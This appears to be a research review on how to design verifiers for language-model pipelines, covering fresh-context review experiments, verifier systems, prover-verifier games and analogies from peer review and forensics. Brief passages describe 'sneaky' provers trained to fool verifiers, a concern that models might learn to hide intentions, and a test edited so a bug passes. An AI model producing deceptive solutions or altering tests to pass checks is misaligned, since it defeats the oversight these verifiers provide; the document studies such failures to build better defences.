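Programs, tutorials and proofs have no single right answer, so a verifier has to read the draft to judge it. The pipeline therefore can't prevent anchoring by hiding the draft, but it can hide the conversation that produced it, the generator's rationale and any sign of who wrote it. The simplest way is to open a new session that contains only the finished work.

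Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models asked to check their reasoning in the same conversation, instead of a new one, often failed to correct it without outside feedback, such as a test result, and sometimes made their answers worse. Song also cites a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found no earlier work in which a prompted model had successfully corrected itself using its own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

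Models have improved since then. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) attributes significant gains in self-correction to larger scale and reinforcement learning. The reasoning models in Tsui's experiments had little or no blind spot for errors in their own turn. But the 2026 paper also reports that current models often falter when verifying research-level proofs.

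In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that even a strong reasoning model overlooked flaws while writing a solution, then recognised them when the researchers separated the final output from the working and added suitable prompts. They suggest two possible reasons. Training may encourage the model to guess or bluff, or the long working may act as misleading support that makes a wrong solution look more probable. They tested neither, but the second would be the same effect Tu and colleagues measured when they showed judges a rationale. For a reasoning model, it may therefore matter more to discard its working than its conversation with the user.

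### The procedure

Song calls the method Cross-Context Review and describes it in four steps:

1. Produce the work in one session.
2. Export the finished text and leave the conversation behind.
3. Open a new session and give it the work and a standard review prompt.
4. Take the findings back to the author session, or to another new one, and revise.

The review prompt asks whether the facts are right, whether the work contradicts itself, whether it would function in its intended setting, whether a reader could misunderstand it and whether anything important is missing. The reviewer describes each problem, gives its location and severity, and suggests a fix.

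For code, the exported work can be a diff, which lists the changed lines. Course slides from UT Austin show a version for Claude Code in which one command saves the changes to a file and a second starts a new run that reads a review prompt and that file. According to the slides, the new context "is not automatically smarter".

A new session is also shorter. Anthropic warns that Claude's performance degrades as its context fills up, and Song puts a typical review at about 5,000 tokens and a typical production session at more than 50,000. Any benefit from a new session could therefore come partly from the shorter context, not only from removing the author's point of view. The distinction hardly matters to someone building a pipeline, since starting a new session both shortens the context and removes the author's point of view.

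The fourth step needs the most care. In Song's experiment, fewer than a third of the findings matched a known error. Applying every finding would lead to many needless changes, so the author session should check each one against the work and run a test where it can.

### What survived of the first experiment

Song published the experiment in March 2026 and later revised its conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each of the 30 pieces then received five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, the altered test in a function that counts business days excluded Sundays but not Saturdays, and one presentation script credited a protocol to the wrong company.

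The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program compared the findings with the list of planted errors. Recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | Findings per piece | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
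| Same session, first review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original prompt | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviews in a new session that saw only the work scored highest, but only 1.5 points above an ordinary same-session review. When the runs are averaged, chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.26). The lead over a new session that also saw the prompt is larger but still falls short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057). Only the lead over a second same-session review is statistically clear (p = 0.004).

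The first version of the paper claimed much more, reporting significant advantages over all three alternatives and stating that the ranking held in every run. Its tests used only the first run, and the F1 scores for each run show how much the results depended on that choice.

| Reviewer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
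| New session, work and original prompt | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Review in a new session that contained only the work ranked first only in run 1. It found 56 planted errors in that run, 37 in the next and 29 in the last, with the same model and the same 30 pieces. A comparison based on one run is weak evidence when repeating the procedure can cut the result by about half.

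Song excluded the third run of the same-session review because Song could not confirm that its records were the reviewer's unedited output. The reviews ran inside Claude Code, and the main session copied their results into files without keeping the raw output. For the third run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. The run scored low, and including it would make the new session's lead over a single same-session review significant (p = 0.043). Song describes the remaining runs as unverified.

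#### Other differences between the conditions

The reviews also differed in language. According to the revised paper, the same-session reviews were in Korean, following the conversation, while the new sessions defaulted to English. Song (2026) reuses the data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* but reports that 20 of the 30 work-only reviews in run 1 were in English and that the other conditions were mostly in Korean. The model may reason better in English, but the matching program may fail to credit correct findings written in English because it compares keywords with a Korean list of errors.

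The matching program has other weaknesses. It counts a finding as correct if the finding names exactly the right line, even if it describes a different problem, and it marks correctly identified defects that nobody planted as false alarms. Song did not check the matches by hand, so the low scores may understate how good the reviews were.

The one clear result is hard to interpret because the second same-session review used a different prompt. It included a warning that the model might have missed something and an instruction to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A model that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported, and the scoring appears to count only errors listed in the second review. The low score could therefore be partly due to the prompt's wording, not only the conversation history.

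Pooling the two same-session reviews gives a fairer comparison. In run 1, they found 53 planted errors between them, while a single new-session review found 56. The new-session review still did better, but run 1 was by far its best run.

Resetting the context also made no obvious difference to which errors the model found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors found in both divided by the number found in at least one. The overlap was 52% between two new-session reviews and 60% between a new-session review and a same-session one. If seeing the conversation had made the reviewer miss particular errors, a new-session review should have found a noticeably different set.

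The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that reviewing in a new session is better than a single careful review in the old one. A new session is still a sensible default, because it takes little effort and the anchoring experiments give independent reasons to discard the rationale. Teams should not expect a large improvement from that change alone.

Song also used the first paper's method to review the paper itself. One new session found 15 errors, including two places where numbers in the abstract did not match the tables. A later session found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Both missed a claim about Tsui's work that used figures not found in Tsui's paper. Song found that mistake only by checking every citation against its source, which a reviewer that sees only the finished work cannot do.

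### More rounds of review

Human reviewers often ask the author a question and then look again. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether this helps a model, using the same 30 pieces and the same model. Every condition began with a review in a new session given only the work. In two conditions, the reviewer then wrote questions for the author, and a second new session reviewed the work along with those questions. In one of these two, the second session also received answers from an "author" session that had been given the work and the questions but not the original conversation. In another condition, the second session was given only the work.

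The table gives averages per piece. The two-round rows combine the findings from both rounds.

| Review | Findings | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Second round sees the questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 29.3% |
| Second round sees questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Second round starts afresh | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

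A second round found a few more errors but raised many more false alarms. With questions and answers, it found 0.37 more planted errors per piece and raised 3.24 more false alarms, or roughly nine for each new error. In one code review, the first round found three planted errors. The second added seven findings, of which one was real and the others were matters of style, speculative worries about performance and hypothetical edge cases. Song attributes this to the pressure that a request to look again puts on a reviewer to report something, even when it has already found all the errors it can.

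Some of the fall in F1 comes from how duplicate findings are scored. A finding that repeats an error already reported counts against precision, and two reviews of the same work tend to repeat each other. The last condition had 5.6 duplicates per piece, compared with 1.4 for a single review. Recalculating F1 from the averages without duplicates gives about 41% for one review, 37% for the version with questions and answers, and 35% for the fresh second review. This removes about two fifths of the gap, but one review still scores highest.

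F1 also treats a false alarm as roughly as bad as a missed error. Where missed errors do more harm, finding 3.1 errors instead of 2.6 may be worth the extra reading, so Song's conclusion that one round is best holds for F1 but not for every use.

In a pilot of the version with questions and answers, the prompt also asked the reviewer to check whether the author's answers were correct, and the reviewer began to criticise the answers instead of the work. In one case, three of its four new findings were about the conversation. A revised prompt told it to use the answers only as reference material, but false alarms fell just slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. Adding text to a verifier's context can thus change what it reviews as well as what it concludes.

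Song recommends using any extra calls for parallel reviews. Keeping only the findings shared by at least two of three separate reviews scored 39.3%. This was well above any two-round design but less than two points above a single review, and it took three times as many review calls.

All of these reviews took place in new sessions, so the study can't show whether reviewing in a new session works better than reviewing in the old one. It does avoid the language problem, because at least 94% of the output was in Korean. The absolute scores also changed between studies, with a single new-session review scoring 28.6% in the first and 37.6% here. Song attributes the difference to a better matching program, but that can't explain why the reviews also contained twice as many findings per piece.

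### How working systems draw the line

Several systems published in 2026 use this kind of separation, and each withholds something different. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for long calculations in theoretical physics. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes and tests instructions for other AI agents. Aletheia, by Feng and colleagues, works on research mathematics. *Verify in fresh context*, part of a course by the software company Vercel, shows developers how to add a verifier to a coding agent.

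| System | What the verifier sees | What it does not see | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver Agent (single steps) | One step and the entries it depends on | The rest of the record | None reported |
| OpenSkill | The task, the output files and reference values | The conversation, reasoning and code | With and without the verifier |
| Aletheia | The proposed solution | The working behind it | Whole agent against a model without it |
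| Vercel's coding agent | The issue, specification, code changes and test results | The builder's private reasoning | None reported |

None of the four ran an ablation that kept the verifier but gave it the hidden material, which would settle whether the separation helps. They either assume that it does or saw a benefit informally during development.

**Solver Agent** keeps a permanent record of every assumption, derivation and computation, and each entry must list the earlier entries it relies on. The step verifier receives only one entry and the full text of the entries it lists. It restates the claim in its own terms, checks whether the listed entries support the claim, and tries to derive the result by another route with its own tools. Besides reducing anchoring, this limit on context makes unlisted assumptions easier to notice, because the verifier sees nothing that justifies a step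 that depends on one.

However, the main solver chooses which steps to send for this check, so a step it wrongly classifies as routine may never be checked. A second verifier reviews the entire record before the system releases an answer. Unlike a verifier that sees only one entry, it can detect a missing step. But the record also contains the earlier verdicts, so this verifier can see which steps have already passed.

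**OpenSkill** has a new session write tests for the files that another session produced. The test writer works out the expected values from the task's inputs or takes them from published sources, and a program then runs the tests. The two sessions share a workspace. Yan and colleagues isolate the test writer through its separate session and its prompt but don't block its access to files, so it could presumably open the code.

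In the ablation on SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning tasks, adding the verifier raised the average score from 74.5% to 80.8% when the system could not search for outside knowledge, and from 80.6% to 82.7% when it could. These results show that the verifier helps, but they don't show whether hiding the code from it contributes to the gain.

Yan and colleagues also compared the verifier's decisions with hidden tests on 84 tasks. The verifier approved 33 of the 41 tasks on which the agent earned some credit (a true-positive rate of 80%) and 25 of the 43 on which the agent earned none (a false-positive rate of 58%). The false-positive rate somewhat overstates the verifier's errors, because 12 of the 25 wrong approvals were for work that passed about four fifths of the hidden tests on average. Two other wrong approvals, involving chemical similarity and code translation, were for completely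 wrong output. Isolation could not have prevented these two, because the verifier lacked the knowledge to write a useful test.

Aletheia alternates between a generator, a verifier and a reviser until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its attempt limit. Human experts graded it at 95.1% on 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored higher than Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system built on the same base model, even when Deep Think used as much computing power or more. Aletheia also differs from Deep Think in its prompts and its revision loop, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separate verifier contributed.

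The verifier also lets Aletheia decline to answer. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of its answers were right. Feng and colleagues report that this ability to decline made research collaborations between people and the system more efficient.

Other mathematics systems use similar loops. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a verification and refinement pipeline that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it. This result, too, is for the pipeline as a whole. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Danus and Ansatz, that store intermediate claims for later use once a language model has approved them. Wrong approvals, like those QED's developers observed, do more harm in this design because later proofs can build on the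 false claim.

For proofs, changing the verifier's task may matter as much as changing its context. *Strict Step-Level Verification* proposes that the verifier expand each step into a more detailed derivation that follows the original reasoning, rather than search for errors directly. A sound step should hold up when expanded, and any gap should become visible when the verifier tries to fill it in.

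Verifiers for coding agents can do more than those in the other systems because they can run the code. In Vercel's design, the verifier gets its own copy of the code in a separate environment and can't edit the files. It receives the builder's test results but uses them only to decide where to look, and reruns the checks itself. It must give evidence for each acceptance criterion separately, so it can't approve the work on a general impression. Any problems it finds go back to the builder, and a person takes over after two failed revisions.

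An exercise in the course shows why rerunning the tests isn't enough. The bug involves names in capital letters, and the developer changes the test so that it no longer covers them. The builder's test still passes, but the verifier should request changes because one of the criteria now has no supporting evidence. A verifier that relied on the builder's report would have approved the work.

A reviewer can catch some faults only if it knows what the code was supposed to do. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a web panel that fetches data every time it is displayed. Nothing in the changed lines looks wrong, but the project's written plan requires the panel to store the data because the service behind it allows only 50 requests a second. The review finds the fault because one of its passes reads the plan as well as the code.

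## What the verifier still needs to see

Only a reviewer that had read the project's plan could find the fault in Anthropic's web panel. Without the requirements, a verifier can judge whether code runs and looks tidy, but not whether it does what the project needs.

A proof can fail in the same way. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes a system for research in applied mathematics whose verifier receives the problem's context so it can flag steps that are correct but too weak. For example, a proof might use a crude constant where the problem requires the result's exact dependence on some quantity. Every line would be true, but the proof would not establish the required result.

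A pipeline also can't hide the rationale when the verifier is checking a proof, because the reasoning is the work to be checked. Showing it carries some risk of anchoring the verifier.

### The argument and the working behind it

A pipeline should show the verifier the generator's presented argument, such as the lines of a proof, because it is part of the work being checked, but leave out the private working, with its guesses and dead ends.

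The verifier may be unable to check a result without seeing the argument for it. It can usually do without the generator's working, because anything the result depends on should also appear in the argument. If something is missing, the argument has a gap, which the verifier should report. A verifier that has read the working may fill the gap without noticing.

Tu and colleagues' results support hiding the generator's reasoning from the judge, at least for short factual answers. In seven of their eight pairings of generator and judge, the judge discriminated better when it didn't see the reasoning.

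A model's working is also an unreliable guide to whether its answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews experiments in which cutting short or corrupting a model's working often left its answer unchanged, though how often depended on the task. So if a verifier finds a mistake in the working, the draft isn't necessarily wrong.

Some systems enforce the distinction. The verifier in *ReasFlow* rejects any proof file that contains leftover thinking or an unjustified step. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026), which translates research mathematics into the formal language Lean, removes comments from the code before a judge compares it with the intended statement. Comments describe what the code should mean, so a judge that read them might approve the description instead of the code. In a second, blind check, another agent translates the code back into ordinary language,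 and the system compares the result with the original.

### Reading steps when solving fails

Blind solving is little use on problems the verifier can't solve. Reading a written solution may still work, because noticing a gap in a step can be easier than finding the whole proof. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) tested this with 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 of those solutions. The experts marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake or used a result without enough support. They judged 58% of the steps correct.

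Each of the three models then graded the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it graded a larger share of steps correctly (the verification rate) than it had written correctly (the solve rate). Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the best generators.

This comparison sets a low bar, though. The solve rate here counts correct steps, so it is not the verifier's solve accuracy. A verifier that approved every step would have a verification rate exactly equal to the solve rate. To do better, it only has to flag more wrong steps than right ones:

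verification rate − solve rate = (wrong steps flagged − right steps flagged) / all steps

The verdicts on whole solutions are stronger evidence. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct, yet its discrimination was 56 points when it judged all 200 solutions. Including its own solutions probably helped, since they made up over a third of the set and contained the errors that were easiest to catch.

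Weaker models did much worse. The table converts the published averages for single steps into the measures used here.

| Verifier | False-positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 67 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 41 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 9 points |

GPT-5 did best, with a discrimination of 73 points. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, so seeing the steps reduces a verifier's need to be good at solving problems but doesn't remove it. One open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step that claimed an equation held everywhere when the solution had shown it at only one point.

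gpt-oss-20B improved substantially at step-by-step checking when it reasoned for longer, but taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick readings made almost no difference. For this kind of checking, a designer should probably try one careful reading before adding votes.

#### Research proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tests a more demanding procedure on 21 AI-written proofs, of which experts considered 11 valid and 10 invalid. For each step, the verifier lists the statements from the proof, the outside theorems and the routine facts that the step relies on. The verifier must give a proof or a precise source for every outside theorem.

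The verifier may call a step flawed only if it can point to a false statement or an invalid inference. A second check then tries to overturn that finding. The system accepts a proof when every step passes, and rejects it if a flaw survives the second check or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

The table gives averages over three runs. Every method used GPT-5.4, and the last three ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

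| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs missed (of 10) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, plain prompt | 8.3 | 2.3 | 52 points |
| Whole proof, in Codex | 7.3 | 2 | 47 points |
| One sentence at a time | 9 | 1 | 72 points |
| Strict step-level procedure | 8 | 0 | 73 points |

Both step-by-step methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so checking the proof in small steps accounts for all of the gain in overall accuracy. The strict procedure caught one more invalid proof than the other and rejected one more valid one. The paper calls its constraints indispensable, but this comparison doesn't support that. They may still be worthwhile where accepting an invalid proof would do serious harm.

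A much simpler method did even better. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when prompted only to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. The proofs come from a public challenge, and the paper suggests that Gemini may have seen the material in training. That is a reasonable concern, but the result leaves open whether a strong model needs the elaborate procedure.

### False alarms from missing background

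All three valid proofs that the strict procedure rejected relied on unstated conventions. One concerned a subgroup of a Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume such groups are linear, meaning matrices can represent them. The verifier lacked this convention and correctly objected that the assumption fails in general. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which are never zero in normal practice but could be under the stated definition.

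The verifier later passed the first proof when it received the missing assumption and a sketch of a reference solution. Either addition could have changed the verdict, and the sketch reveals far more than the assumption does. Still, the original objection was sound given the verifier's context, so telling it to be less strict would have been the wrong remedy.

Background can be too general to help. Giving the reviewer the original prompt did not improve reviews in Song's experiment. A useful note gives the verifier information that could affect the verdict, such as "all groups here are linear". It should come from the person who set the task, because a note from the generator is another claim to check.

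### Training the generator to write checkable solutions

The anchoring experiments suggest hiding the rationale from the verifier, because it can make a wrong answer look right. Prover-verifier games instead aim to make the rationale trustworthy enough to show. They train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. The idea draws on interactive proofs in computer science, in which a checker with limited computing power tests the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover.

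Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to school mathematics at OpenAI. They wanted two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

In practice, they aimed for a high true-positive rate on the helpful prover's work and a low false-positive rate on the deceptive prover's. Training went in rounds:

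1. A small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier provers.
2. A larger model learns to write solutions in two roles. The helpful role calls for right answers that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong answers that convince it.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

Let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for solutions to the same problem by a prover in the same role. The prover's reward is:

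R = V if V > 0 and the answer suits the role  
R = −V if V > 0 and the answer doesn't suit the role  
R = −1 if V ≤ 0

A right answer suits the helpful role and a wrong one suits the sneaky role.

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get answers right. It became accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, the contractors found them as easy to judge as the starting model's, and they were right much more often.

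The verifier also became harder to fool. When new sneaky provers attacked verifiers that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, some attacks succeeded until the fourth round of training. When the verifiers had about a hundredth, no attack succeeded after the initial round.

This addresses the problem Tu and colleagues found, where a polished rationale made judges accept wrong answers. The verifier in the game trains on many persuasive wrong solutions with correct labels, so it has a chance to learn that polish isn't evidence. Zhou's experiments showed that rewarding persuasion alone is dangerous. Kirchner and colleagues trained a variant that rewarded only the verifier's score, and continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

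The protection covers only provers like those used in training. A team that buys its generator from another company can't assume the generator was trained in such a game against the team's verifier. The method also needs problems with known answers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, which is discouraging for pipelines that use one model in both roles.

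Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original game's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

#### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of this loss arose because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and a readable solution. They proposed leaving the reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a readable solution. They also worried that training the reasoning to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions.

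Kim and Lee built this version. They train a solver only for correct answers and then keep it fixed. A translator rewrites each solution for a small verifier and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the correct answer, argues for a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
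| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The 22.3% may exaggerate the advantage, because the prover in that comparison could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be a main cause of the prover's low score. The models were also small and old.

Kim and Lee describe the translations as shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people find them easier to check. The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator still had to write up those answers. A pipeline that adds a rewriting step without training the verifier alongside it could produce the polished but wrong rationales it was meant to avoid.

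### The write-up against the full trace

If a model's working contains discarded ideas, a checker might do better by ignoring it. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compared including the working with leaving it out, using a checker that chooses the best of eight solutions. Instead of text, this checker reads hidden states, the numbers inside the generator as it writes.

The full-trace version used the hidden states from both the working and the write-up that followed, while the answer-only version used only those from the write-up. The test used MATH-500, a set of competition problems. AUROC here is the chance that the checker scores a right solution above a wrong one for the same problem.

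| Generator | AUROC, full trace | AUROC, answer only | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.669 | 0.736 | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.672 | 0.884 | 86.3% | 87.0% |

Leaving out the working clearly improved the ranking for the larger model, though accuracy rose by less than a point. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the working may reflect a wrong idea that the model later abandons.

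The result supports focusing on the finished solution, but it doesn't show what happens when a text-reading verifier can't see the working. The generator had the working in context when it produced the write-up, so the write-up's hidden states can still carry information from the working.

### Different context for different roles

A pipeline can also give each part of the checking job its own context. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among six model roles, which share no conversation and pass one another only structured records. An ordinary program computes the verdict from their reports, so no role can approve the work by itself.

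| Role | Job | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Lists the claims that the work makes | Never sees the results of checks |
| Compiler | Turns the task into requirements for the final result | Sees only the task and a description of the starting files |
| Critic | Looks for missing or excessive requirements | Can't run anything |
| Oracle | Proposes a test for each requirement | Can search the web but can't run the test |
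| Executor | Runs the test | Doesn't decide whether the evidence is sufficient |
| Judger | Reviews the test and its result | Can order a rerun but can't award a pass |

The most important restriction is that the compiler has no access to the finished files, the agent's answer or the record of the agent's actions when it sets the requirements for the final result. This material therefore can't lead the compiler to replace the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests provided. But the compiler may read all of it for the intermediate claims in the agent's argument.

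Requirements taken from the task can expose faults that official tests miss. One task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and gave an equation the result had to satisfy. A program passed the benchmark's tests, but the executor tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the equation failed. The matrix had entries above 10²³, so the fault might never matter in practice.

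Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 computer tasks, each with five recorded attempts, some passing and some failing. The system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model to score transcripts. Ties for first place counted as successes, which may favour a system with a few broad verdicts over one with fine-grained scores. The new system also ran tests and took tens of minutes per attempt.

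The comparison doesn't show that the restrictions on context helped, because Sun and colleagues never removed them. During these experiments, only instructions in the prompt limited each role's tools.

Material hidden at one stage can still be used as evidence later. In one task, an agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The agent got the ranking wrong, and the verifier confirmed the answer from the agent's own record of that ranking, even though the record had been hidden from the compiler. When a stronger model filled all six roles, the system withheld full approval.

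Both models also rejected a video-processing program that had passed the official tests, because it imported `sys`, a module that comes with Python but wasn't among the three libraries the task permitted. Most programmers would probably assume that such a list covers only extra packages. The verifier's context included the requirement but not that convention, much as the proof checker's context didn't include the fact that its groups were linear.

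### What to show, hide or delay

The table gives a default for each item that can enter the verifier's context. "Show after committing" means the verifier sees the item only after recording its own answer or findings. An asterisk marks a choice that rests mainly on argument, because nobody has tested it separately or the measurements are too weak to settle it.

| Item | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
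| Task statement and requirements | Show* | The verifier can't otherwise tell whether the work does what somebody asked for |
| Conventions and background | Show* | Unstated conventions caused all three false alarms in the strict proof test |
| Source documents and trusted reference answers | Show | A human reference helped GPT-4o judge even the questions it got wrong itself |
| Draft with one answer that a program can compare | Show after committing | Blind solving accepted far fewer wrong drafts than scoring did, with a verifier that could solve most of the problems |
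| Answer that is hard to find but easy to test | Show* | Solving again wastes the advantage of checking |
| Proof or program | Show* | The steps or the code are what the verifier has to check |
| Open-ended writing | Show | Singh's judges agreed less with people when they had only notes |
| Explanation attached to a short answer | Show after committing* | It may contain evidence, but it can also sway the verifier's own answer |
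| Private working | Hide | Tu and colleagues' judges usually discriminated better without it |
| Conversation history | Hide* | The designer can copy any requirements into the task statement and leave out the rest |
| Generator's test results | Show after committing* | They can suggest where to look, but the verifier should rerun the tests |
| Earlier reviews | Show after committing* | The verifier can compare findings without starting from somebody else's |
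| Authorship | Hide | Removing labels reduced one model's harmful switches much more than its helpful ones |
| A note that the work has passed a check | Hide* | It invites trust without giving the verifier anything to examine |

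## Separate calls compared with separate people

Journals, employers and forensic laboratories had to decide what a checker should see long before language-model pipelines existed. Separate calls can copy how these organisations divide work and control information, but they don't bring the different knowledge that a second person would.

### Crowd workers who find, fix and vote

In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) described a word-processing tool that sends passages to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. By their rule of thumb, about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, corrected only one spelling. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced one adjective with ten.

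Their remedy, called Find-Fix-Verify, gives each stage of the job to different people. To shorten a paragraph, the tool works as follows:

1. **Find:** ten workers mark passages that could be shorter, and the tool keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix:** five workers rewrite each passage. They see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked part.
3. **Verify:** five new workers see all the rewrites, with the changes highlighted, and vote out those that contain language errors or alter the meaning.

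The tool separates finding problems from fixing them because a worker who did both would tend to choose the easiest problem. It also bars workers who wrote a rewrite from voting, so they can't vote for their own work. This removes the writer's stake in the result, but the voters still read the rewrites and can be influenced by the text.

Bernstein and colleagues checked the grammar of 126 suggested rewrites and found 37 ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these and 15 of the 89 grammatical ones. They therefore kept 83% of the grammatical rewrites (the true-positive rate) and 49% of the ungrammatical ones (the false-positive rate), a discrimination of 34 points. The vote raised the share of grammatical rewrites from 71% to 80%. The voters' judgment may have been somewhat better than these rates, because they also had to remove rewrites that changed the meaning, and some of the 15 grammatical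 rewrites they removed may have done that.

The proofreading version did better, finding 33 of the 49 errors in five texts and fixing 29 of them, even though 28 of the 62 corrections workers proposed were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are much better at checking than at writing. They did not test a version that let fixers vote, so the results don't show how much banning them from voting contributed.

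A pipeline can copy the three stages with separate calls. The ban matters less in a pipeline, because a model has no payment at stake and, as Roytburg and colleagues found, most of a judge's apparent preference for its own work has other causes. But Soylent's five voters were different people, while five calls to one model are closer to one person voting five times with no memory of the earlier votes.

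### Hiding information and delaying it

A pipeline that removes authorship labels but leaves a proof in view is like blind peer review, which hides who wrote a paper but shows the reviewer its whole argument. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* describes a field study that compared reviews with and without authors' names for submissions to the 39th annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Hiding the names reduced disparities for Asian first authors, but the overall results were less clear-cut than the researchers had expected. Treating authors more fairly also doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch more errors, since an anonymous argument can still persuade them of something false.

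Forensic examiners face a wider range of influences. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners judged prints they had judged before. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements when researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. An examiner doesn't need that information to compare two prints, so a laboratory can have a case manager withhold it.

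The suspect's fingerprint is harder to deal with because the examiner needs it for the comparison, but seeing it may affect how they read a smudged print from the crime scene. In sequential unmasking, the examiner therefore studies the crime-scene print and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's. The FBI put more emphasis on this order after it wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the change in emphasis was at least partly a response to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

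The procedure closely resembles commit-first judging. The examiner has to commit to a reading of the crime-scene print, which corresponds to the problem, before seeing the suspect's print, which corresponds to the draft.

The original version let examiners change their first analysis freely, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, restricts the changes. A laboratory might cap their number, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. It could also have examiners record their confidence at the start, then accept changes to low-confidence readings but require a blind review by another examiner for changes to high-confidence ones.

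A pipeline can enforce such rules more easily than a laboratory. A program can store the verifier's first answer and block later edits, or send any change to a fresh call. The fresh call's context doesn't include the first analysis, whereas an examiner who has seen the suspect's print can't forget it.

#### Does the order protect the verdict?

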